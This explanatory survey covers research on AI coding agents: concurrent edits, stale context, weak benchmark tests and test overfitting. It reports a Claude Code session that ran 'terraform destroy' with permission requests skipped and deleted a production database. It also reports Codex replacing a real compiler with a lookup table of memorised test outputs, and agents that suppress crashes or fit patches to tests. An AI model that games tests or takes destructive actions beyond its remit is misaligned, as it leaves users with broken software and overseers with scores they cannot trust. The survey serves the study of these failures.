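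The edits lowered the average success rate by 7.7 points. The drop was small for the two best models, Claude Opus 4.8 (85.2% to 83.3%) and GPT 5.5 (80.5% to 79.2%). MiniMax M2.7, which had ranked third, fell from 76.5% to 62.7%, and Qwen3-Coder-480B fell from 57.2% to 40.7%.

Scores fell because the edits conflicted with the task, not because the agents were interrupted. Seven of the models lost an average of 7.2 points with conflicting edits, but their average changed by only 0.1 points when the edit was compatible with the task. Tan and colleagues also tested the edit and the message announcing it separately on four models. The edit alone lowered all four scores, by 1.0 to 9.5 points, while the message alone changed them by between −2.0 and +3.0 points. Announcing the edit did not reliably help the agents deal with it.

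The researchers then examined runs that failed on tasks the same model had solved without interference. In 63.3% of them, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. In another 13.9%, the agent had replaced it with something incorrect. Claude Opus 4.8 differed from most models, leaving the conflicting code active in only 17.2% of its failures and replacing it incorrectly in 37.9%. Of the sampled runs in which the agent acted against the final edit, 28% still failed.

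Even the best models were less steady on longer tasks. On 25 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 56% to 46% and GPT 5.5 from 64% to 56%. With two runs per task, the larger drop is only five runs out of 50.

Whether keeping the user's code is a mistake depends on what the user wants. The agent has a bug report that requires one behaviour, and then the user changes the code to do something else and tells the agent. An agent that keeps the user's code may have understood the situation. Many developers would want the agent to stop and ask, but the benchmark scores only the final code.

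To do well on both benchmarks, an agent has to work out whether other people's edits fit the task, because no simple policy works on both. It would do badly on SWE-Touch if it always preserved those edits, and on SWE-Shift if it always restored its own version.

### Do agents overwrite each other's edits?

Suppose two agents read the same file. The first adds a function and saves. The second then overwrites the whole file with a version based on what it read earlier, which deletes the first agent's function. Database engineers call this a lost update.

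When someone else edits the workspace while a coding agent is working, their edit seems to get lost less often than one might expect. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested which of an operating system's protections exist in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. In its experiment on concurrent edits, the other party's edit survived in all 99 valid runs with real models. That result is still compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 3%.

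Only Claude Code's write tool rejects a write based on an outdated read. In the other products, the edits survived because of how the agents happened to work, such as by rereading the file before changing it. Even Claude Code's check doesn't cover every write. Li and colleagues found that such checks belong to individual tools, so an agent can use the shell to make a write that the file tool would refuse.

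*Aegis OS* (2026) reports a much worse result. Three agents added features to the same Rust file, and the last to write, Codex CLI, overwrote the others' work, leaving only one of the three features. None of the ten trials produced a warning. Timing may explain the difference between the two studies, because rereading a file protects another agent's edit only if that agent has already saved it.

### Refusing writes based on old reads

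The most direct safeguard is to make every write tool behave like Claude Code's. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a system called STORM that gives each file a version number. A read returns this number with the content, and a write must include the version the agent expects. If the target file or another file the agent has read has a newer version, STORM rejects the write and returns the target's current content with a list of what is out of date. It also briefly reserves the file for the agent whose write it rejected, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work.

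A version check can miss conflicts in meaning, such as when one agent renames a function while another adds a call to the old name elsewhere. *Aegis OS* describes a system that merges the changes in a private copy and runs the compiler before it touches the shared files. This caught the conflict in all ten trials. Whether this works depends on the language. In the Python shop from the first section, `r["score"]` would still compile after a colleague renamed the field to `stars`, and would fail only when the line ran.

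Dividing the files between agents doesn't solve the problem either. In an example from *CoAgent* (2026), agent A is correcting three services that run a bad version of their software, while agent B is creating a trial copy of one of them. B reads the service's settings before A has corrected them, so the copy gets the bad version. A then fixes the three services on its list, which doesn't include the new copy. Both agents did their jobs and never wrote to the same place, but the copy still runs the bad version.

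Checks that run only when an agent saves something also miss outdated reads by an agent that saves nothing. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), one agent filed a ticket and later revised it, while another read the first version and passed the work on without saving anything. The old information went through in three of 100 sessions. The experiment used GPT-4o, a much older model, but the checking rule would leave the same gap with any model.

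### Correcting what the agent remembers

Another approach is to deal with the stale observation itself. Liu and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on 40 questions, each of which requires facts from several documents. They put a false fact into a document, let the agent read it, and then restored the original text. An agent that relied on its first reading would probably answer wrongly. With no interference, all three models answered all 40 questions correctly. The table shows how many they answered correctly with it:

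| Method | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Alert that a file has changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Mandatory look at the differences | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Concord | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Alerts helped mainly when they led the agent to reread the file. In GLM 5.2's runs, the agent was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread the file after an alert, and in 6 of the 22 where it didn't. Forcing the agent to look at the differences before answering worked better, but it used far more tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

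Concord, the researchers' own system, edits the agent's context directly. It records which file and lines each tool result came from. When those lines change slightly, Concord replaces the old text in the context with the new text. If the change is large, it leaves the old result out of the next prompt and instructs the agent to read the file again. Across the three models, Concord used 46.4% fewer tokens than the method that requires the agent to look at the differences.

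Those perfect scores come from question answering, and Concord has yet to show the same results on code repair. The agents could search, list and read files and submit an answer, but they had no shell and no tests. The prototype also detects only edits made through one patching tool, so it would miss a colleague's change to the shipping threshold in a text editor. Rewriting an old tool result would probably also lose some of the computation that Codex saves by leaving earlier text unchanged.

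*CORVUS* (2026) describes a related design that avoids storing old copies of files. The agent registers the files it needs, and the harness inserts their current contents into the prompt at every step. For each file, the history contains only a note that the agent registered it.

The best evidence on whether such measures help with code comes from an additional experiment by Huang and colleagues on five systems, which did not include the three with the highest paired success. They first told the agent that something had changed, then also let it refresh its view of the workspace, and finally also removed the conversation from before the change. Together these steps raised paired success by 6.0 to 8.7 points, but only to between 10.9% and 17.5%. Removing the old conversation contributed most in four of the five systems, so outdated context probably does mislead agents. A larger token budget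 helped up to a point, but quadrupling it from 4 million to 16 million tokens added less than 0.3 points.

### When the harness compresses the context

Liu and colleagues note that Concord does not correct summaries, plans or decisions that the agent derived from a stale observation. Suppose the harness compresses the shop agent's history into a summary that includes "orders under 100 are charged for shipping". If the threshold then drops to 50, no tool result remains for Concord to repair, so the agent still reads the old rule in the summary.

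Compression can also lose information that is still correct. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which standing constraints dropped out of compressed contexts.

One remedy is to keep important information outside the conversation. *StateHarness* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds this to Claude Code. The agent keeps separate records of its current problem and hypothesis, its findings, related code and unfinished work. Fixed rules copy the most recent entries into a short brief, so no model has to summarise the whole history again. Before certain edits, such as a change to a function's interface, the system also searches for callers, tests and documentation that may need to change.

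With Claude Sonnet 5 as the model, the agent completed 35.3% of refactoring sequences in full, up from 29.4%. That could be a difference of only one sequence out of 17. The pass rate on checks for follow-up work, such as updating imports and documentation, improved more clearly, from 87.0% to 95.4%. In a separate test with 37 sequences of related bugs, the agent fixed 39.5% of the bugs, up from 35.1%, but it broke 23 previously passing tests, up from 16. It also used about 40% more tokens.

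These experiments don't show how much compressing the context harms an agent. StateHarness adds records, reminders, searches and occasional reviews together, and Zou and colleagues did not measure which facts a compressed context had lost. Their case studies also show that an agent can remember a problem and still not fix it. In one run, the agent recorded that its data-compression program had missed the required values and that further adjustment might be needed, then finished without trying again.

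### A production database lost to an old state file

Alexey Grigorev, the founder of the online course provider DataTalks.Club, lost his production database while using Claude Code with Terraform. Terraform creates and removes cloud infrastructure and lists the resources it manages in a state file.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers production setup including its database and snapshots*, Grigorev wanted to move a second website onto the infrastructure DataTalks.Club already used, although Claude had advised against it. He had Claude run Terraform without the state file, so Terraform had no record of what already existed.

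The agent later set out to remove newly created resources. Grigorev writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that he did not notice Claude had unpacked an archive of his Terraform files, replacing the current state file with an older one. He let the agent run `terraform destroy` because it seemed logical for Terraform to remove what it had created. The command deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the rest of the production infrastructure. Rootly's interview with Grigorev, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, adds that the agent was running in a mode that skips permission requests.

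This is one person's account of one incident, and several human decisions contributed to what happened. The incident also shows a limit of the remedies above. If the agent had reread the state file just before running the command, its observation would have been current, but the file itself no longer matched what Grigorev believed he was deleting. Terraform can list everything a destroy command would remove before removing it, and the production database should have been on that list.

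## How often is a change that passes its tests still wrong?

When researchers ran extra tests on patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, between 8% and 20% of the patches failed. In a separate study, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing patches, though often for reasons other than bugs. Tests also reject correct patches, but nobody has a good estimate of how often, because most audits count faulty tasks instead of wrongly rejected patches.

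Both kinds of error occur even when an agent makes an honest attempt. Later sections cover agents that tailor their code to the tests or fetch the published fix.

### Two kinds of error

A test suite can accept a wrong patch or reject a correct one. *CWE-bench* (2026) points out that both errors can affect a team that uses automated checks to accept agents' patches. They can also affect anyone who chooses an agent by its benchmark score.

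Let c be the share of an agent's patches that are correct, f the share of wrong patches that pass, and m the share of correct patches that fail. Then:

```
pass rate                       =  c(1 − m) + (1 − c)f
wrong share of passing patches  =  (1 − c)f / pass rate
```

Suppose a test suite lets through 20% of wrong patches and fails 10% of correct ones. With two invented agents, the results would be:

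| | Correct patches | Pass rate | Wrong share of passing patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger agent | 80% | 76% | 5% |
| Weaker agent | 40% | 48% | 25% |

Both pass rates are within 8 points of the true rates because the two errors partly cancel out. But on the same tests, a quarter of the weaker agent's passing patches are wrong, compared with a twentieth of the stronger agent's. The share of passing patches that are wrong therefore depends on the agent and the tasks as well as the tests.

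### Running more tests on patches that passed

Aleithan and colleagues reported weak tests in SWE-bench in 2024, in *SWE-Bench+*. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, measured how many wrong patches pass because the grader runs only the test files edited for the original fix. They collected 877 passing patches from three agents that had solved 53% to 62% of SWE-bench Verified, and ran all of each project's test files on them.

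They counted a patch as wrong if it failed a test that the reference patch passed. They ran each of these tests 20 times with the reference patch to exclude tests that fail at random, and ignored tests that only check formatting. That left 68 wrong patches, or 7.8%. One of them was meant to make Django encode session data in an older format. It passed the benchmark, but a test in another file failed because Django's existing function for decoding that format couldn't read the result.

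Even a project's full test suite covers only what its developers thought to test, so Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, which uses a language model to write tests that pass with one of two patches and fail with the other. They found that 29.6% of the agents' passing patches behaved differently from the reference patch. The developers' full test suite would have missed more than four fifths of these.

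One example comes from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. A user reported that creating a point with ordinary coordinates failed with the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted" when automatic evaluation was off. The reference patch corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The agent's patch skipped that check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the error but also let SymPy accept points with imaginary coordinates.

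An agent's patch can differ from the reference patch and still be correct. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the differing patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51. If the sample is typical, between about 11% and 31% of the passing patches were wrong, depending on how many of the undecided ones were wrong. Better tests wouldn't settle most of these cases, because someone would first have to decide what the software should do.

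In UTBoost, Yu and colleagues had a language model write extra tests, then manually reviewed every case where an agent's patch and the reference patch gave different results. They identified 36 tasks with inadequate tests across SWE-bench Verified and the smaller, 300-task SWE-bench Lite. One task asked for a curve-fitting function to handle missing data. A patch passed the original test, in which both x and y had missing values, but crashed when only x did.

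On the 26 affected tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 92 of 584 passing patches (15.7%) failed the new tests. On the 23 affected tasks in SWE-bench Lite, 170 of 599 (28.4%) failed. These rates apply only to tasks known to have weak tests, so they would be lower across each full benchmark.

Yu and colleagues also found mistakes in how the grading program read the test results. When a Django test's log entry ran over two lines, the program treated the description "Regression for #9362" as the test's name. After fixing this and similar faults, they identified 64 wrong patches in SWE-bench Lite and 79 in SWE-bench Verified that the benchmark had recorded as passing. Together, the new tests and the repairs exposed 345 such patches.

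### Checking whether a test can fail

Developers can test their tests before relying on them. Suppose the agent working on the shop's rating function has now found the correct fix:

```python
def average_rating(reviews):
    scores = [r["score"] for r in reviews if r["score"] is not None]
    if not scores:
        return None
    return sum(scores) / len(scores)
```

It also adds a test for reviews that have a comment but no score:

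```python
def test_review_without_score():
    assert average_rating([{"score": None}, {"score": 4}]) == 4
```

The test passes. To check whether the test depends on the fix, the developer removes the two new lines and runs it again. It still passes, because the old code already ignored the missing score and returned 4, so the test is no evidence that the fix works. A test that used a list containing only the review without a score and expected `None` would fail without the fix and pass with it.

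This removal check takes one extra test run, and SWE-bench selects its fail-to-pass tests in the same way. But a test can pass the check even when the fix is wrong. `test_no_scores` passes it with the agent's original, faulty patch, because `average_rating([])` crashes once the `if not reviews` lines are removed.

Mutation testing, which dates from the 1970s, can reveal this kind of gap. A tool makes a small change to working code, which produces a "mutant", and runs the tests. If at least one test fails, the tests have caught the mutant. If they all pass, the mutant has survived, and the tests may not check the behaviour that it altered. With the correct function above and the three tests from the first section, five possible mutants give these results:

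| Change to the code | Result |
|---|---|
| `return None` becomes `return 0` | Caught by `test_no_scores` |
| `len(scores)` becomes `len(reviews)` | Caught by `test_ignores_missing_score` |
| `if not scores` becomes `if not reviews` | Survives |
| `/` becomes `//`, which rounds down to a whole number | Survives |
| `if r["score"] is not None` becomes `if r["score"]` | Survives |

The mutant with `if not reviews` has the same fault as the agent's original patch. The one with `//` survives because both averages in the tests happen to be whole numbers. Two more tests catch them:

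```python
def test_only_comments():
    assert average_rating([{"score": None}]) is None

def test_fraction():
    assert average_rating([{"score": 5}, {"score": 4}]) == 4.5
```

The last mutant behaves differently only when a customer gives a score of 0, because Python treats 0 as false and the filter drops it. If the shop's ratings run from 1 to 5, this can't happen, so the mutant is equivalent to the original and no test should reject it. If customers can give 0, the tests have another gap. The developer has to know the shop's rules to tell which applies.

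### Building stronger tests from wrong patches

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, applied mutation testing to all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Instead of swapping single symbols, they had a language model write whole patches with subtle mistakes. The method works as follows:

1. A language model reads the issue, the reference patch and the developers' tests, and writes more tests. It then looks for new tests that depend on details of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message, and makes them less specific.
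2. A program finds the lines of code that affect the changed lines or depend on them. The model writes tests for any of these lines that no test has executed.
3. The model writes mutant patches that resemble the reference patch and pass the original tests but contain a fault.
4. Three language models vote on whether each mutant concerns the issue and whether it is equivalent to the reference patch.
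5. If a faulty mutant passes the new tests, the model writes a test that rejects it. If an equivalent mutant fails, the model relaxes the test responsible.

The researchers then ran the new tests on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents and rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same patches. The top agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. The new tests exposed at least one wrong patch in 251 tasks, compared with 198 without the mutants. Two of the researchers read 100 of the rejected patches and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes.

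The researchers checked all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 where the generated tests were too strict because they required something specific to the reference patch, despite steps meant to prevent this. They corrected those tests before calculating the main result. Excluding the 53 tasks instead gives 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2%.

Even in the paper's main example, the patches may not be wrong. A Django issue asked for the code that opens a PostgreSQL database to pass the password through an environment variable, which must be text. The reference patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five agents' patches didn't. They passed the original test, which used a text password, but failed a new test with a non-text password, such as a number. Those patches are wrong if Django should accept a password written as a number, but Yu, Cao and colleagues' summary of the issue doesn't mention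 that case. A Django maintainer might consider such a password a mistake in the user's settings.

A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily have better tests. The same method lowered scores by an average of 14.6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 16.5 points on a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the best agent at the time solved only 45.9%.

### When the crash stops but the bug remains

The usual test of a security fix is a proof of concept, an input that makes the vulnerable program crash. Many benchmarks count the bug as fixed if the patched program no longer crashes on that input. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) compared this test with a more demanding one. They collected 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects in C, C++, Go and Rust, along with the tests that maintainers added when fixing them.

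| Model | Crash stopped | Existing tests passed | Maintainers' new tests passed | Share of crash-stopping patches that failed the new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

All columns except the last are shares of the 112 bugs. With Claude Opus 4.7, 101 patches stopped the crash, and 33 of those failed the maintainers' new tests. Nearly all patches passed the projects' existing tests, so those tests were little help in telling good patches from bad.

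Le and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bug in the programming language PHP. Its `range` function produces a list of values between two endpoints, and it crashed on `range(9.9, [])`, where one endpoint is an empty list. The maintainers corrected the condition that wrongly treated these arguments as text. A more defensive patch could check the types just before the crash and raise an error unless both endpoints are text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But the defensive patch also raises an error on `range(9.9, '0')`, a valid call in which PHP should convert the text to a number, and only the maintainers' new test covers that call.

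The share of crashes stopped also depended heavily on what the researchers told the agent. On the 25 C and C++ bugs, telling Claude Sonnet 4.0 how to build and test the project raised that share from 72% to 92%, but the share passing the maintainers' tests rose only from 28% to 36%, or two more bugs. On the 62 Go bugs, giving the agent a short program that triggered the crash raised the share of crashes stopped from 69.4% to 95.2% and the share passing the maintainers' tests from 41.9% to 48.4%. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be chance.

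*PatchBench* (2026) reports that Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the 300 tasks in SEC-bench, which supplies one crashing input for each bug. This score, based on crashes alone, may overstate the agent's ability to fix bugs, because some patches may only suppress the crash and the agent may have memorised some of the published fixes.

Failing the maintainers' tests doesn't prove that a patch leaves the program vulnerable either. Le and colleagues note that such tests can also check a project's conventions and intended design, which a bug report may not explain. Their 33 patches didn't do what the maintainers wanted, but some may have fixed the vulnerability.

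### What maintainers would merge

A patch can also work and still not be good enough to merge. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, first studied this on a small scale in its *Research Update* of August 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of runs. METR reviewed 15 of the model's pull requests and found none that a maintainer could have merged without changes.

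Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. One of those four had a fault in its main function. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to get each of the four ready to merge. METR's own staff made these judgements, not the projects' maintainers.

For a larger study in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. They decided whether to accept each patch or request changes, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

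The maintainers also reviewed 47 reference patches, which their projects had merged years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. Many of the rejections were probably close calls, because the maintainers rated the patches about 90% of the way to being mergeable on average. The approval rate therefore doesn't mean that a third of the patches are wrong. METR divided the agents' approval rates by the 68% baseline, so a model with a 34% approval rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

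After this adjustment, approval rates averaged 24.2 points below the scores from SWE-bench's automated grader. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The adjustment assumes that maintainers judge agents' patches as strictly as human ones. It also relies on only 47 reference patches, and METR's margin of error doesn't include the uncertainty in that baseline.

The 24-point gap reflects complaints about style as well as faults. Maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: failure to solve the problem properly, damage to other code, and poor code quality, such as wordiness or ignoring the project's standards. All three reasons applied to some patches that had passed the tests, in proportions that varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more faults in the main function of its passing patches. The improvement from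 Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

Some features of the study made rejection more likely than in ordinary work, and others made it less likely. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually respond to comments and try again. METR doesn't claim that the models were unable to satisfy a maintainer. But it asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which would normally count against a pull request. The maintainers also had no CI results, although METR told them when a patch had passed the benchmark's tests.

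### Correct patches that fail

Tests can also reject correct patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark) had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. The rate is probably much lower among the other 362 tasks, because models usually passed those.

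METR's maintainers found far fewer wrongly rejected patches. They reviewed 31 patches that had failed the automated grader, covering 27 tasks, and considered the rejection a mistake in only one task. The two results are compatible because the samples differed. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, and a faulty test is a likely reason for repeated failure. METR's patches came from models of varying strength, including some old ones, so a larger share of its rejected patches were probably wrong.

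OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation after another audit, which it reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Experienced software engineers, five to a task, reviewed the same 286 and judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither group examined the unflagged tasks.

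These tasks had four main kinds of defect. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned. Some descriptions left out requirements that nobody could reasonably infer, and others pointed towards the wrong behaviour. Some tests checked too little and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose this last defect as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review.

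A broken task doesn't always cause a correct patch to fail. The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, but only 72.6% of its tasks were sound, even by the lower count of broken tasks. The models must have passed some broken tasks, perhaps because the tests were weak or because the models guessed or remembered what the tests required.

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks (31%) in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. Fixing the defects mostly raised scores, by up to 12 points across 19 agents, so the original benchmark had failed some agents for reasons other than their ability.

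Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, recorded the faults in their own verifiers. Their benchmark asks agents to revive software that no longer runs or to rebuild an engineering program from its specification. Before testing any agents, they had to set tolerances, write reference solutions and decide which results should pass. They logged 28 defects, and in all but one case they had at first blamed the model. Of the 28, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted wrong work.

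Four of their tolerances were too tight for the task's prescribed method to meet, which the researchers found by solving each case exactly as instructed and measuring the remaining error. They found other defects when several models independently produced the same "wrong" answer. For example, three models agreed on certain foreign-currency amounts, and the reference answer turned out to contain a scale factor that the specification never defined.

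One of the two defects that let wrong work pass was in a fluid-flow simulation task. After the researchers renamed one field in its output, a 134-line program passed every check without simulating anything. It used formulas printed in the task description and reported zero for a quantity that the verifier should have calculated itself. The three strongest models had written real simulations, although the task didn't require them to.

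The ratio of 24 to 2 probably exaggerates how much more common false rejections are. Researchers look for the reason when a strong model fails, and may find a faulty verifier, but they have less reason to investigate when it passes, so a verifier that accepts wrong work can go unnoticed for longer.

Even with good tests, a grading program can fail a correct patch if it applies the tests badly. In one of Le and colleagues' cases, an agent correctly fixed a bug in the Go web framework Fiber and, as instructed, updated a test. The maintainers had edited the same test file in their own fix. When the grading program tried to add their version, the two sets of edits conflicted, and the program recorded the patch as a failure. Such conflicts affected up to about 32% of the bugs in one full run. Le and colleagues' grading program now restores the original test files before adding the maintainers'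 tests.

### Why the percentages cannot be pooled

The main results look similar enough to invite an average:

| Source | What the researchers examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 877 passing patches from 3 agents | Failed another of the project's own tests | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | The same patches | Behaved differently from the reference patch | 29.6% |
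| Yu, Cao and colleagues | 11,041 passing patches from 30 agents | Failed generated tests | 19.8% |
| Le and colleagues | 101 crash-stopping patches from Claude Opus 4.7 | Failed the maintainers' new tests | 32.7% |
| METR | Patches from 5 models on 95 tasks | Gap between the grader's scores and adjusted maintainer approval | 24.2 points |
| OpenAI | 731 SWE-bench Pro tasks | Task broken in at least one way | 27.4% or 34.1% |
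| Buchanan and colleagues | 89 Terminal-Bench tasks | Defect in the task | 31% |

Several of these figures are close to 30%, but they measure different things. Wang and colleagues' 29.6% includes patches that may be correct. Le and colleagues' 32.7% is a share of patches that had passed a single crash test, which is much easier to pass than SWE-bench's tests. The figures from OpenAI and from Buchanan and colleagues are shares of tasks and don't measure how many patches the benchmark graded wrongly. METR's figure is a difference between two success rates across all attempts, not a share of the passing patches.

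The results also depend on which agents and tasks the researchers chose. Even with the same tests, a smaller share of passing patches can be wrong when the agent is better. In Le and colleagues' experiment, 43.7% of the crash-stopping patches made with Claude Sonnet 4.0 failed the maintainers' tests, compared with 32.7% of those made with Claude Opus 4.7. Most of the models behind the SWE-bench results are older than Opus 4.7, so those percentages may not apply to current agents.

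The studies are also not independent. UTBoost, SWE-ABS and Wang and colleagues' experiment all use SWE-bench Verified, so they detect some of the same weak tests. Within SWE-ABS, 30 agents attempted the same tasks, so one weak test can account for many of the rejected patches. The disputed Django password test accounts for 25 of them.

Grading errors matter less for comparing agents if they affect all the agents equally. In Terminal-Bench, the repairs changed scores by up to 12 points but barely changed the ranking. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.958, where 1 means no change. With SWE-ABS's stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, the correlation was 0.82, and the leading agent lost first place. Someone using SWE-bench Verified to choose between two agents with similar scores could therefore pick the wrong one.

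## Why do agents satisfy the tests rather than the request?

An agent that edits until the tests pass stops at the first change that passes, whether or not it is correct. This can happen without any attempt to cheat. In some experiments agents wrote code that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected answers, but more often they built what the tests checked and neglected the rest of the request.

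### How retries let wrong changes through

Suppose a test suite accepts 5% of wrong patches, and an agent is working on a task it can't solve, so every attempt is wrong. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is:

```
1 − (1 − 0.05)^n
```

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of producing a wrong patch that passes the tests, the chance of at least one such patch is 23% over five attempts, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty. The tests don't get worse, but each attempt gives the agent another chance to produce a wrong patch that passes.

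Allowing retries also raises the share of passes that are wrong. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks at the first attempt and can't solve the other 50, but each attempt at those has a 5% chance of passing the tests with a wrong change. With one attempt per task, about 52 or 53 tasks pass, and 5% of those passes are wrong. With up to ten attempts, about 70 pass and 29% of those passes are wrong, so the score rises by more than 17 points without the agent solving any more tasks.

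Real attempts are not independent, so the 40% could be too high or too low. An agent that misreads a bug report will probably misread it the same way ten times. If the shop's agent takes "no scores" to mean "no reviews", all ten patches share that fault, and either all pass or all fail. But the agent can also use error messages such as "expected 4.5, got 4" to correct its next attempt. This makes a later attempt more likely to pass than an earlier one, even if the agent still misunderstands the task.

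*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes an earlier experiment on how this develops over a long run. Agents tried to speed up 43 GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The agents could measure how fast each kernel ran by itself, while the researchers also measured whether it sped up the training of a whole model. After 10 steps, 26.4% of the kernels ran faster by themselves but didn't speed up training. After 100 steps, the figure was 57.8%. Some of those kernels may have been real improvements to a part that wasn't slowing the training down. Still, the longer the agents worked, the less reliably their own measurement indicated whether training was faster.

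### The same problem in automated program repair

Overfitting patches, mentioned in the first section, come from the same kind of selection. Many early repair programs generated large numbers of small edits to faulty code and kept one that passed the tests. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith et al., 2015) showed on student programs that such patches often failed tests the repair program had not used. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) raises the same concern about SWE-bench and notes that it is unclear how many teams submitting results account for it.

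*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured test overfitting on 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, one system wrote a patch and another wrote a test from the bug report. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated test on the first try, but 50 of them (21.8%) failed the project's own tests. For the other 220 tasks, the model revised the patch or the test for up to 15 rounds. Another 22 patches then passed the generated test, but 14 of them (63.6%) failed the project's own tests. With the older GPT-4o, the failure rates were 33.0% for patches that passed on the first try and 59.1% for those that passed after revision.

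Revision can't have caused all of this difference, because the tasks that needed it were probably harder. Some of the generated tests were also wrong, and Ahmed and colleagues didn't separate bad tests from bad patches. But revision gave Claude a net gain of only five solved tasks, after subtracting one patch that was already correct and two correct ones that revision broke.

In one case, Django's admin pages displayed the JSON value `{"foo": "bar"}` with single quotes, as Python would print it. The model's first patch failed the generated test, which used exactly that value. The model then revised the patch to convert the value to JSON and show a blank placeholder if the conversion failed. This version passed the generated test but failed the project's hidden test, which also included a value that can't be converted and that Django should display as ordinary text.

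### A compiler that memorised its tests

In the main experiment in *SpecBench*, agents write whole programs, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. (An unrelated benchmark by Hamblin and colleagues has the same name.) Each of the 30 tasks has a written specification and two sets of tests. The visible tests check features one at a time, while the held-out tests combine them, as a real user would. For a database, a visible test might join two tables, and a held-out test might join them, group the result and filter the groups. *SpecBench* uses the difference between the two pass rates to measure how far the agent fitted its program to the visible tests.

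Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their held-out results varied widely. Some of the programs that Zhao and colleagues describe in detail are:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| C compiler that memorised outputs | 97% | 0% |
| Genuine C compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% |
| SQL database with separately built features | 100% | 35% |

Codex wrote the first of these. It ran the visible test programs through GCC, a compiler already on the machine, and stored their outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. The "compiler" computes a fingerprint of the program it receives, looks the fingerprint up in the table and generates code that prints the stored output, so it can't compile any other program.

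Codex was working inside AIDE, a search program that generates several versions of a solution and continues from the one with the best score. Earlier in the run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines. AIDE had access only to the visible score, and the lookup table scored 44 points higher on it, so AIDE selected the table and dropped the compiler.

Such exploits were rare. The SQL database's failure was more typical. Its grouping and joining code each worked on their own, but the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join. No visible test required the two to share information. A human programmer who tested one feature at a time could easily make the same mistake.

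Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between the two scores a "reward hacking gap", after the term for exploiting a flaw in the measure of success. That name implies more intent than the evidence supports. If combining features is harder than building them, an honest but limited agent will also do worse on the held-out tests, and the researchers say the database agent was not deliberately gaming the tests. The gap does show how much the visible score overstates the quality of the program. For every tenfold increase in program size, the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

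### When the tests contradict the request

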